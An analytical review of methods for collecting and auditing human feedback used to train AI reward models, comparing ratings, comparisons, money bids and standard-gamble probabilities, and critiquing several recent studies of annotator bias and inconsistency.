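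The gap is still plausible. "Slightly better" is one step from the middle of the scale and "much better" is two, so a smaller random error can change the preference recorded for "slightly better". Random error alone would produce this gap, even if people had no tendency to answer near the middle. The repeat test cannot detect bias, because a person who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent. The researchers also did not vary the scale.

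They nevertheless dropped the "slightly better" answers when they trained and tested their reward model, which left 291 of 673 preferences. This probably removed noise. But if people say "slightly" when a comparison is hard as well as when the difference is small, as the models of valuation predict, the remaining data over-represent pairs of responses that are easy to compare.

### Predictions that remain untested

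None of these experiments varied how hard responses were to judge or compare while holding their quality constant, and none tested the effect of adding a third response. The models' predictions about ratings, comparisons, graded comparisons and rankings are therefore untested.

None of these experiments changed the range or midpoint of a rating scale either, although that manipulation gave the clearest results with lotteries. A simple version would give two groups the same responses and the same five-point format but different labels. The middle of the scale would mean "good" for one group, with more grades above it, and "poor" for the other, with more grades below it. Annotators who are sure that a response is good should call it "good" on either scale. If annotators are unsure and choose grades near the middle, the first group should call more responses "good" than the second, and the difference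 should be largest for the responses that are hardest to judge.

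## Asking for feedback in money or in probabilities

Developers could ask annotators for the size of a preference instead of inferring it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked annotators how much they would pay to receive the better of two AI responses instead of the worse one. This bid equates a sum of money with an improvement in the response, so the critique of certainty equivalents applies to it more directly than to a rating or a comparison. The critique also suggests asking for a probability instead.

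### What comparisons leave undecided

Training a language model involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a training run on comparisons. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher at the end than at the start. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each example matters.

Suppose models A and B answer four prompts differently. On the first, A recommends a safe dose of a medicine and B a dangerous one, and the safe answer is worth 10 points more. On each of the other three, B's answer is better written, which is worth 3 points. A is the better model, by 10 points to 9. An annotator who compares the answers prompt by prompt records one win for A and three for B. But the annotator would record the same results if the safe dose were worth only 5 points more, and then B would be the better model. A training method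 that uses only these results must pick the same model in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

Whitfill and Slocum generalise the example in their Theorem 4.1, which states that no method that learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the results would still be the same in both cases.

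The theorem doesn't show how often comparisons lead to the wrong model. It also treats the result of each comparison as fixed, whereas Bradley–Terry training infers the size of a preference from how often annotators disagree. Whitfill and Slocum reply that agreement is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two preferences as about equal in size. Shubatt and Yang's model explains why, since two responses that differ only in a spelling mistake are as easy to compare as any two responses can be.

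A second argument against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. Whitfill and Slocum found that annotators' bids clustered more tightly than they would under a logistic distribution. But the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair, and does not specify how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

### Bidding for better responses

The annotators ranked two responses to a prompt, then typed the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one instead of the worse one, though nobody actually paid. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers earning about $15 an hour, produced over 25,000 judgements of conversations from Anthropic and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. For some judgements, they instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement that counted as 1. The annotators reported that bidding made each item take 6–10%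 longer. Only one person judged each training item, and on a small shared set the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

To train a reward model on a bid w for moving from response y to response y′, Whitfill and Slocum minimise

L = (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)².

A bid of $5 therefore sets a target reward gap of 5. With enough data, this method provably always finds the best available model, provided that bids equal true gains and an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they already have.

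Their experiments compare two versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on feedback without a separate reward model. One version learned from comparisons and the other from bids. In the first experiment, annotators judged three prompts and then said which of two models, differing only on those prompts, they preferred overall. Training on bids favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, bids were right 91.7% of the time and comparisons 33.3%. This is the most direct test of the theorem, but the same annotators supplied the bids and the overall verdicts, so some may have added up the numbers they had just given.

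The second experiment used simulated feedback, and training on the size of each preference led to 50% higher reward than training on its direction. Those labels contained no error, so the result shows what perfect cardinal feedback would be worth, not what human bids are worth. In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a small model from the French company Mistral on the real judgements:

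| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on bids |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the response that annotators preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by the bid | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, for pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
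| Won against OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on bids gave higher accuracy on substance and lower accuracy on style than training on comparisons, as the theory predicts. But the evidence is thin, because neither method did much better than a coin toss overall and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. The results also depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the first row's figures were 50.0% for comparisons and 65.0% for bids, and with a stronger one both fell to 34.0%.

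Bids contain more information than the order of the responses. A model trained on bids predicted new bids with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. But a model could achieve this by learning how the annotators tend to bid, including any distortions they share.

### Are the bids compressed?

Khaw and colleagues found that bids for lotteries rise less than proportionally with the prize. If bids for responses do the same, they will understate large improvements relative to small ones. Suppose that each bid equals the true gain raised to the power 0.7. The safe dose, worth 10, gets a bid of 5.0, and each of the three better-written answers, worth 3, gets 2.2. The three small bids add up to 6.5, so B wins although A is better. A would win only if the safe dose were worth more than 14.4 points, compared with 9 if bids equalled true gains.

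Compression does less harm when one gain is much larger than the others. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and two improvements in style are worth 0.2 each. Raising these values to the power of 0.7 still leaves the medical correction far ahead. Bids should therefore prevent the worst mistakes that come from counting wins, but they may still get trade-offs wrong when the values are close. Whitfill and Slocum do not test for compression.

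A British survey on road safety offers a close parallel. O'Reilly, Hopkin and colleagues (1992), in *The Value of Road Safety*, randomly assigned people to answer questions about injuries in money or in probabilities. The 414 people in the money group stated what they would pay each year for a safety feature that reduced the risk of an injury. The 409 people in the other group imagined that they already had the injury. They could accept its usual consequences or try a treatment that would either restore normal health or leave them worse off, for example dead, and they stated the risk of failure at which they could hardly decide. The researchers expressed both sets of answers as fractions of the value of preventing a death:

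| Injury | Probability answers | Money answers | Money ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent pain and substantial restrictions | 0.233 | 0.872 | 3.7 |
| Some permanent restrictions | 0.151 | 0.631 | 4.2 |
| Recovery within 1–3 years | 0.055 | 0.229 | 4.2 |
| Recovery within 3–4 months | 0.020 | 0.207 | 10.4 |

People's answers in money implied that a few months of recovery was a fifth as bad as death. These answers also barely changed with the amount of protection. When the feature prevented three times as many cases of one injury, people offered only about a quarter more money, so the implied value per case fell by more than half. Interviewers reported that some people seemed to have a fixed budget for safety, which they offered whatever the injury or the risk. An annotator could similarly have a usual price for "a better answer" and adjust it too little for how much better the answer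 is.

O'Reilly and colleagues saw no obvious major bias in the probability answers. Those answers could still be too low, because people who treat their current health as a reference point may be reluctant to gamble with it. But the money answers changed little when the risk changed threefold, which is a fault by any standard.

### Suggested amounts and differences in wealth

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators typed a number into an empty box without seeing a list of amounts. But those who valued improvements relative to a reference were given a starting point, and Whitfill and Slocum do not report whether a different reference would have changed the relative sizes of the answers.

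To account for differences in wealth, they divide each annotator's bids by the standard deviation of those bids, because a rich annotator may bid more than a poor one for the same improvement. The road safety survey, where income affected the amounts people offered but not the value they placed on injuries relative to death, supports this approach.

The differences between people can be large. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four AI models, then rank them, rate them from 0 to 100 and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers told participants only afterwards that no subscriptions were for sale. After they allowed for the model, the topic and technical failures, differences between people accounted for 62% of the remaining variation in bids but only 23% of the variation in ratings. Wealth may be one reason, but misunderstanding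 probably played a part too, because people who did better on questions about what a winning bidder would pay bid less.

Dividing an annotator's bids by their standard deviation does not help if the annotator bids zero for every model, because those bids show no difference between the models. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 18.2% of bids were zero, and most of the variation in zero bids was between people. The correction can also remove real differences in importance. If one annotator sees mostly medical prompts and another sees mostly requests for birthday messages, dividing gives both sets of bids the same spread. Each of Whitfill and Slocum's training items had only one annotator, so their data cannot be used to distinguish a generous bidder from a person with important prompts.

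Despite these problems, bids contain some information about quality. Kirk and colleagues found that a person's bids and ratings favoured the same model 72.3% of the time, about as often as the same people's ratings and rankings agreed on the best model (68.8%). In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) found that ratings of an AI model's writing explained less than 1% of the variation in bids among 117 people, who each made one bid of up to $15 for access to the model they had chosen. This seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' result, but the study compares different people, so it cannot show whether one person would pay more for a better response. The bids also had no real consequences.

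### The same question in probabilities

Suppose a user asks whether they can deduct the cost of a home office from their taxes. The best of three responses is correct and clear, the middle one is correct but hard to follow, and the worst is confidently wrong. The annotator chooses between

- the middle response for sure, and
- the best response with probability p, otherwise the worst.

The annotator takes the gamble when p is 95%, takes the sure response when p is 60%, and cannot decide when p is 80%. If the worst response has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, the middle one has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. To this annotator, getting the facts right is worth four times as much as making a correct response clear. An annotator who rated the responses 5, 3 and 1 would have implied that the two improvements were worth the same.

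A probability equivalent suits this purpose because a language model is a kind of lottery. It can give different answers to the same prompt, and Whitfill and Slocum's theory ranks models by the average reward of their answers. That average should use the utility that describes choices between gambles over responses. Payments in money measure this utility only under the extra assumption about the value of a dollar. Probability equivalents don't need that assumption, and the annotator gives up no money, so wealth should matter much less. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying lottery choices in future work.

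The annotator can choose between a sure response and a gamble instead of stating a number. The choice shows whether the response's utility is above or below p. Theorem 4.1 does not apply to such choices because it concerns comparisons between single responses. A developer could show different values of p to different annotators and estimate the value of p at which half of them accept the gamble.

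If annotators do state a number, they could shift it towards the midpoint. Under the rule used earlier, which puts a weight of 0.7 on the true answer and 0.3 on the midpoint, 0.8 becomes 0.71. Getting the facts right would then seem worth only 2.4 times as much as making them clear. An annotator who treated the sure response as a reference point would instead give too high a number. Laboratory studies of probability equivalents give reason to expect both effects, but they don't show which would be larger for text.

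### A scale that changes with the prompt

A more basic problem is that every prompt has its own best and worst response. In the example with models A and B, each prompt has only two answers, so the better one always gets a utility of 1 and the worse one 0. A gains 1 point from the safe dose and B gains 3 from its better writing. This is the same result as counting wins, which discards the information that Whitfill and Slocum want to collect.

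Their theory shows what has gone wrong. Two sets of rewards r₁ and r₂ describe the same preferences between models only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x),

with a above zero. The term b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, so each prompt may have its own zero. But a must be the same for every prompt, and a scale that always runs from that prompt's worst response to its best changes it.

A gamble that spans two prompts would solve this if the annotator reported probabilities accurately. The annotator could choose between a sure improvement in the writing on one prompt and a chance p of replacing the dangerous dose with the safe one on another. If the gains are 3 and 10, the annotator is indifferent at p = 0.3. The three improvements in writing are then worth 0.9 of the medical correction, so A correctly ranks higher. But under the same pull to the centre, the annotator reports 0.36 instead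 of 0.3. The three improvements then add up to 1.08, so B wrongly ranks higher, as it did with compressed bids.

The distortion could be worse for very small gains. An improvement worth 0.2% of the medical correction should have a probability equivalent of 0.2%, but the rule turns it into about 15%, so seven such improvements would outweigh the correction. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts much less distortion near the ends of the scale. Even so, a developer would do better to link large and small gains through intermediate ones than to ask for tiny probabilities.

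### What earlier uses of the question show

Health economists call this question a standard gamble and use it to measure the utility of health states, usually on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. According to *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, researchers generally consider the standard gamble to have the strongest theoretical basis of the commonly used choice-based methods.

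The choice of endpoints causes trouble there too. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* notes that when death is the worst outcome, the utilities of better states can come so close to 1 that rounding makes them look equal. If the worst response to a prompt explained how to make a poison, the utilities of most harmless responses might also bunch together near 1. The interviewers in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* instead used each patient's most and least preferred results of breast reconstruction as the endpoints. They then asked about further, "chained" gambles, a technique that could also link the scales of different prompts.

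People can find the question hard. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes an earlier attempt to use the standard gamble by post, which failed because many patients struggled to understand the task. In the road safety survey, where interviewers explained the questions in person, the probability group answered 85% of the test questions about risk correctly and the money group 97%. Wording can also affect the answers. *Parents of healthy children assign lower quality of life measure to scenarios* reports that standard gambles gave lower values when an otherwise identical illness was labelled "cancer". An alarming word in an AI response might have a similar effect.

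Researchers can try to correct the answers afterwards. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) compared standard gambles with time trade-offs, in which people give up years of life for better health. The two methods gave significantly different values for three health states, but the differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for probability weighting, loss aversion and the declining value of extra years. Measuring these traits in every annotator would take many extra questions, however.

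Computer scientists adopted the standard gamble long before language models became common. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that a program can learn a reward by asking whether it exceeds some number, and that a standard gamble can replace this question with a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), researchers estimated the utility functions of 15 people from their answers to standard gambles about money.

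Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, come closest to asking about AI assistance. They studied how people value a PowerPoint toolbar that suggests text styles and is sometimes wrong. Asking for an exact probability gives the most information, but they considered such questions "practically impossible to answer with confidence". Instead, they asked people to choose between a toolbar of constant quality and one that was excellent with probability p and poor otherwise, at different values of p. Thirteen people imagined the options. Eight others tried them, completing ten short tasks with each toolbar, and the variable one was excellent in a fraction p of its tasks.

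The two groups' average utilities differed significantly overall, but for only one of the 18 individual outcomes, and a test on so many outcomes is unreliable with 21 people. The imagined gambles were hard to explain and sometimes produced inconsistent answers, while the experienced ones took two hours instead of 30 minutes and tired people out. A compromise, in which people experienced five gambles and imagined the rest, took an hour and gave results closer to those from full experience. It could similarly help annotators to see ten sample conversations, eight with the best response and two with the worst, instead of the words "80% chance".

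### An experiment that would compare them

No published study appears to have compared money and probability questions about AI responses. An experiment could randomly assign annotators to value the same improvements either in money or in probabilities. The improvements should cover several prompts and range widely in importance, and researchers could control the size of each one by planting errors in good responses. Everyone in the probability group would value the improvements against the same large reference improvement, to keep the scale the same across prompts.

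The simplest test of compression is to ask about two improvements separately and then together. If the value of a model is the sum of its values on different prompts, as Whitfill and Slocum's theory implies, the joint answer should equal the sum of the separate ones. For two gains of 3 points, the compressed bids described above would be 2.2 each and 3.5 together. The probabilities, pulled towards the centre, would be 0.36 each and 0.57 together. In both cases the joint answer is about a fifth below the sum of the separate ones, so the test can detect either distortion even when nobody knows the true values.

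To test whether the scale matters, half of the money group could answer on a slider that ends at $5 and half on one that ends at $20. For half of the probability group, the reference improvement could be twice as valuable, which should halve their probabilities but leave the ratios between them unchanged.

The money group could make real payments. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants received equal sums and used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to bid for an AI tool that could help them earn $0.50. Responses are harder to sell this way, because an annotator who has read both has no reason to pay for either. Annotators could instead bid for the better model's help with their next ten questions, and the probability group could face gambles over which model they would get.

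The final test would be to predict direct choices between whole models that differ on several prompts, as in Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment, but with different people making the choices. If the two formats differed in accuracy by as much as bids and comparisons did there (90% against 83%), the experiment would need roughly 370 independent choices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person made several choices.

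## Audits of human feedback already collected

Most feedback datasets use a single format, so researchers cannot tell from them how the same annotators would have answered on a different scale, but they can still find other problems. Some annotators rated the same response twice and others rated near-identical requests, so researchers can check whether those ratings agree. They can also compare recorded preferences with the scores of a reward model.

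Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), ask whether such data contain preferences at all. They start from survey research that Philip Converse published in 1964. When people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often almost unrelated, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues place them at one end of a range and genuine preferences at the other:

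| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Information about the annotator's values | Cases found in the PRISM dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | None | 25 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | None | 4 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot, which depends on what the annotator happens to notice | Weak | 14 |
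| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Useful | 1 |

They propose four diagnostics: repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, and check whether an annotator's answers to related items are consistent. None of these would detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer means "informative". All four could also miss a steady pull towards the middle of the scale, because it would move the compared answers in the same way.

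### Repeated and reworded items

In PRISM, an earlier dataset from Kirk and colleagues, people rated responses in their own conversations with AI models on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had judged very similar material. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, so the gaps in many of the others may reflect real differences in quality. In 44 of those 65, the responses also came from the same AI model, and the average gap was 35 points.

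One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello", which the researchers count as a non-attitude. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers class this as a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

These labels are interpretations. The researchers classified each case by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they labelled all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Careless clicking could produce the same scores. The setting may also have changed, because a reply such as "You're welcome!" can follow good advice in one conversation and bad advice in another. The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are.

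In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings within seven pairs of similar requests. An annotator's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%). However, four of the seven pairs were not equivalent, and in 106 of the 240 cases the annotator had given the higher rating to the request that the researchers also considered more harmful. After allowing for this, they counted 78 cases (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent.

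The three equivalent pairs are more informative:

| Subject of both requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

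For the app, many annotators changed their ratings a lot but the average hardly moved, so averaging over annotators would remove most of the inconsistency. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and adding annotators would not remove that difference. The wording alone may have caused it, as the idea of constructed preferences predicts. But the first version was about ignoring alarms and the second was about maximising power output, so annotators may have thought the second was less reckless.

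### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper claims that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. The detailed results support a weaker claim. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points.

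The changed labels come from simulations that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating passed 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from all of them, changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The figure of 18.6% may add the two together, although only the first involves removing inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues also do not compare these results with removing annotators at random, which would change some close votes too.

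A more serious problem is that the measure of inconsistency does not use repeated answers. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy or child harm, by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything they rated. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

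Suppose two annotators both give 0 to five harmless prompts. For five prompts in a harmful theme, the first annotator gives 100 every time, while the second gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The first has a ratio of 0 in that theme and the second a ratio of about 0.9. But the second annotator may be distinguishing minor harms from serious ones, and might give the same ratings a week later. The second annotator's average is also lower. The reported correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating could therefore arise even if every annotator would give the same ratings again.

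If a pull to the centre shrank all of a person's ratings by the same proportion, the ratio would not change, because both variances would shrink by the same factor. Random clicking would move the ratio towards 1 and the average rating towards 50, so it could explain the lower harm ratings if careful annotators average more than 50. Constructed preferences would make ratings sensitive to wording, but the ratio does not measure that sensitivity directly.

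Comparing how the two halves rated plainly harmless and plainly dangerous prompts would help to separate these explanations. If the less consistent half were drawn to the centre of the scale or clicking at random, they would rate the harmless prompts higher than the other half did, and the dangerous prompts lower. If they were just more permissive, they would rate the dangerous prompts lower but would not rate the harmless ones higher.

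Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistencies because they persisted among people who passed attention checks, but the paper gives no separate figures for that group. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it when recruiting. No one has tested whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model.

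They suggest that developers repeat at least 5% of items, which they estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Using a different scale for some of the repeats would also show whether the scale shifts the answers.

### Comparing labels with a reward model

Another way to audit feedback is to check whether a separate reward model agrees with it. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five public datasets of response pairs in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the preferred response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of computer code. Its creator had deliberately added bugs to the rejected versions, so the better response was probably easier to recognise.

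One of the four datasets was HelpSteer2, for which Wang and colleagues had collected both ratings and comparisons. Djuhera and colleagues built pairs from average ratings instead of using the comparisons. The rated qualities include verbosity and complexity, so if the averages covered all of them, a long-winded response could have ranked higher without being more helpful. In most of the resulting pairs, the two responses had similar reward scores.

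Near-ties could account for much of the disagreement. If 40% of pairs were effectively tied and the winner was arbitrary, a reward model that judged every other pair correctly would agree with only 80% of the labels. A rating scale that compresses differences would create more ties. The audit did not compare the same pairs under different scales, so it cannot show that the scale had this effect.

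The rate at which a reward model agrees with the labels also cannot show how many labels are wrong. If the labels and the reward model are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of pairs. They would agree equally often if the labels were perfect and the reward model was right about 75% of the time.

The reward model is not a neutral standard either. Its developers trained it with the Bradley–Terry model on several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose scores came from OpenAI's GPT-4. UltraFeedback is also one of the five audited datasets and supplied part of another. The reward model therefore learned from the same kind of labels it is used to check, and the audit would miss any bias they share. A second reward model produced a similar spread of score differences on two of the datasets, but this does not show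 that the two models' scores contradicted the labels on the same pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues have some evidence that the disagreements matter for training. Keeping only the pairs in a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, on which the reward model agreed with the label raised the average benchmark scores of two language models by less than one point. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score differences lowered performance, though this left only about 40% of the data. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so better scores do not prove that the removed labels misreported what people preferred.

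### Changes in an annotator's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider whether strain changes how a person judges. Annotators may work long hours or read distressing material, and many share an employer and working conditions. Strain could then shift their judgements in the same direction, and averaging across annotators would not cancel the shift.

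Let p₀ be the probability that annotators prefer a response in the absence of strain. If a fraction f of the judgements come from people under strain, and strain changes the probability by δ, the recorded preference rate is

(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

If strain affects 20% of judgements and raises the probability of choosing one response by 15 percentage points in those judgements, a preference rate of 50% becomes 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this creates a reward gap of 0.12 between two responses that should have equal rewards. Training can magnify the gap. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from an earlier example, the optimal language model would make the favoured response 3.3 times as likely, relative to the other, as it would have been without the bias.

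Shared conditions also reduce the amount of information in a dataset. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The bias fδ would be the same even if every annotator worked independently. All of these values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for this kind of work.

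Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that annotators under strain will favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The most direct test would be to follow individual annotators and check whether this preference grows as they see more distressing content, but only companies hold the necessary data. Outsiders can examine the finished models instead. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, with at least five responses per prompt from each model. Researchers would measure features such as how early a response offers validation and how much of it suggests practical help.

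They plan a pilot on three successive training stages of one open model but report no results. Even a positive result would show only that the models differ in emotional style, since deliberate design choices or other training data could also cause that difference. Their evidence that annotators are under strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from work comparing responses.

The framework treats p₀ as the preference that developers should recover. That is reasonable if strain distorts judgement, but every annotator is in some mental state when judging. Someone who has just read an upsetting conversation may understand what a distressed user needs better than a relaxed annotator does.

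Fatigue could also strengthen a pull to the centre by making judgements noisier, as it may have done in Khaw and colleagues' experiment. If it affects annotators who see responses in random order this way, their ratings should move closer to the middle late in a session. A company with time-stamped ratings could check this without collecting new data, although random clicking by tired annotators would produce much the same pattern.

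### Trusting some judgements less than others

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct biased feedback during training. They add a reliability parameter β to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(β(r(i) − r(j))).

Developers usually give β the same value for every judgement. Horter and colleagues instead have an AI model estimate the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

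β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke bias, pairing each correct answer with a biased one. In one well-known example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. All the annotators in the test were simulated, and they preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

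On the larger of two datasets, with about 29,000 questions, a language model trained with the adjusted β answered correctly 67.6% of the time. The same model was correct 42.4% of the time before this training, and only about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. On the smaller dataset, the adjusted method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% with a fixed β, but its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant on the 21 test questions.

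Lowering β makes a judgement count for less but does not reverse it. When biased choices outnumber correct ones by three to one, the reward model ranks the correct answer higher only if the correct choices have a β more than three times as large. The method therefore needs a judge that can recognise the biased answer. It beat a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias that the AI judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four kinds where the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and to correct the judge on kinds of bias where it tended to pick the wrong answer.

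β could also be used to correct the problem that Shubatt and Yang's model predicts. In the earlier example, the reward gap was 1.39 for a pair of similar responses and 0.20 for a dissimilar pair with the same difference in value. Setting β at about 0.14 for the dissimilar pair, instead of 1, would make the gaps equal. Singhal and colleagues set β by the estimated difficulty of a judgement. Horter and colleagues, who cite that work, object that this discounts correct and biased answers to a hard question alike. When there is no correct answer, that may be an advantage, because a developer can estimate how hard two responses are to compare without deciding which one people ought to prefer.

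Horter and colleagues assume that the correct answer is what the annotator would prefer without the bias. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right about non-attitudes, some judgements reflect no such preference, and changing β cannot recover one. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they override them only where psychologists have shown that people reason badly. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, where the answer follows from logic, but it would not justify discounting an annotator's opinion about tone or style.
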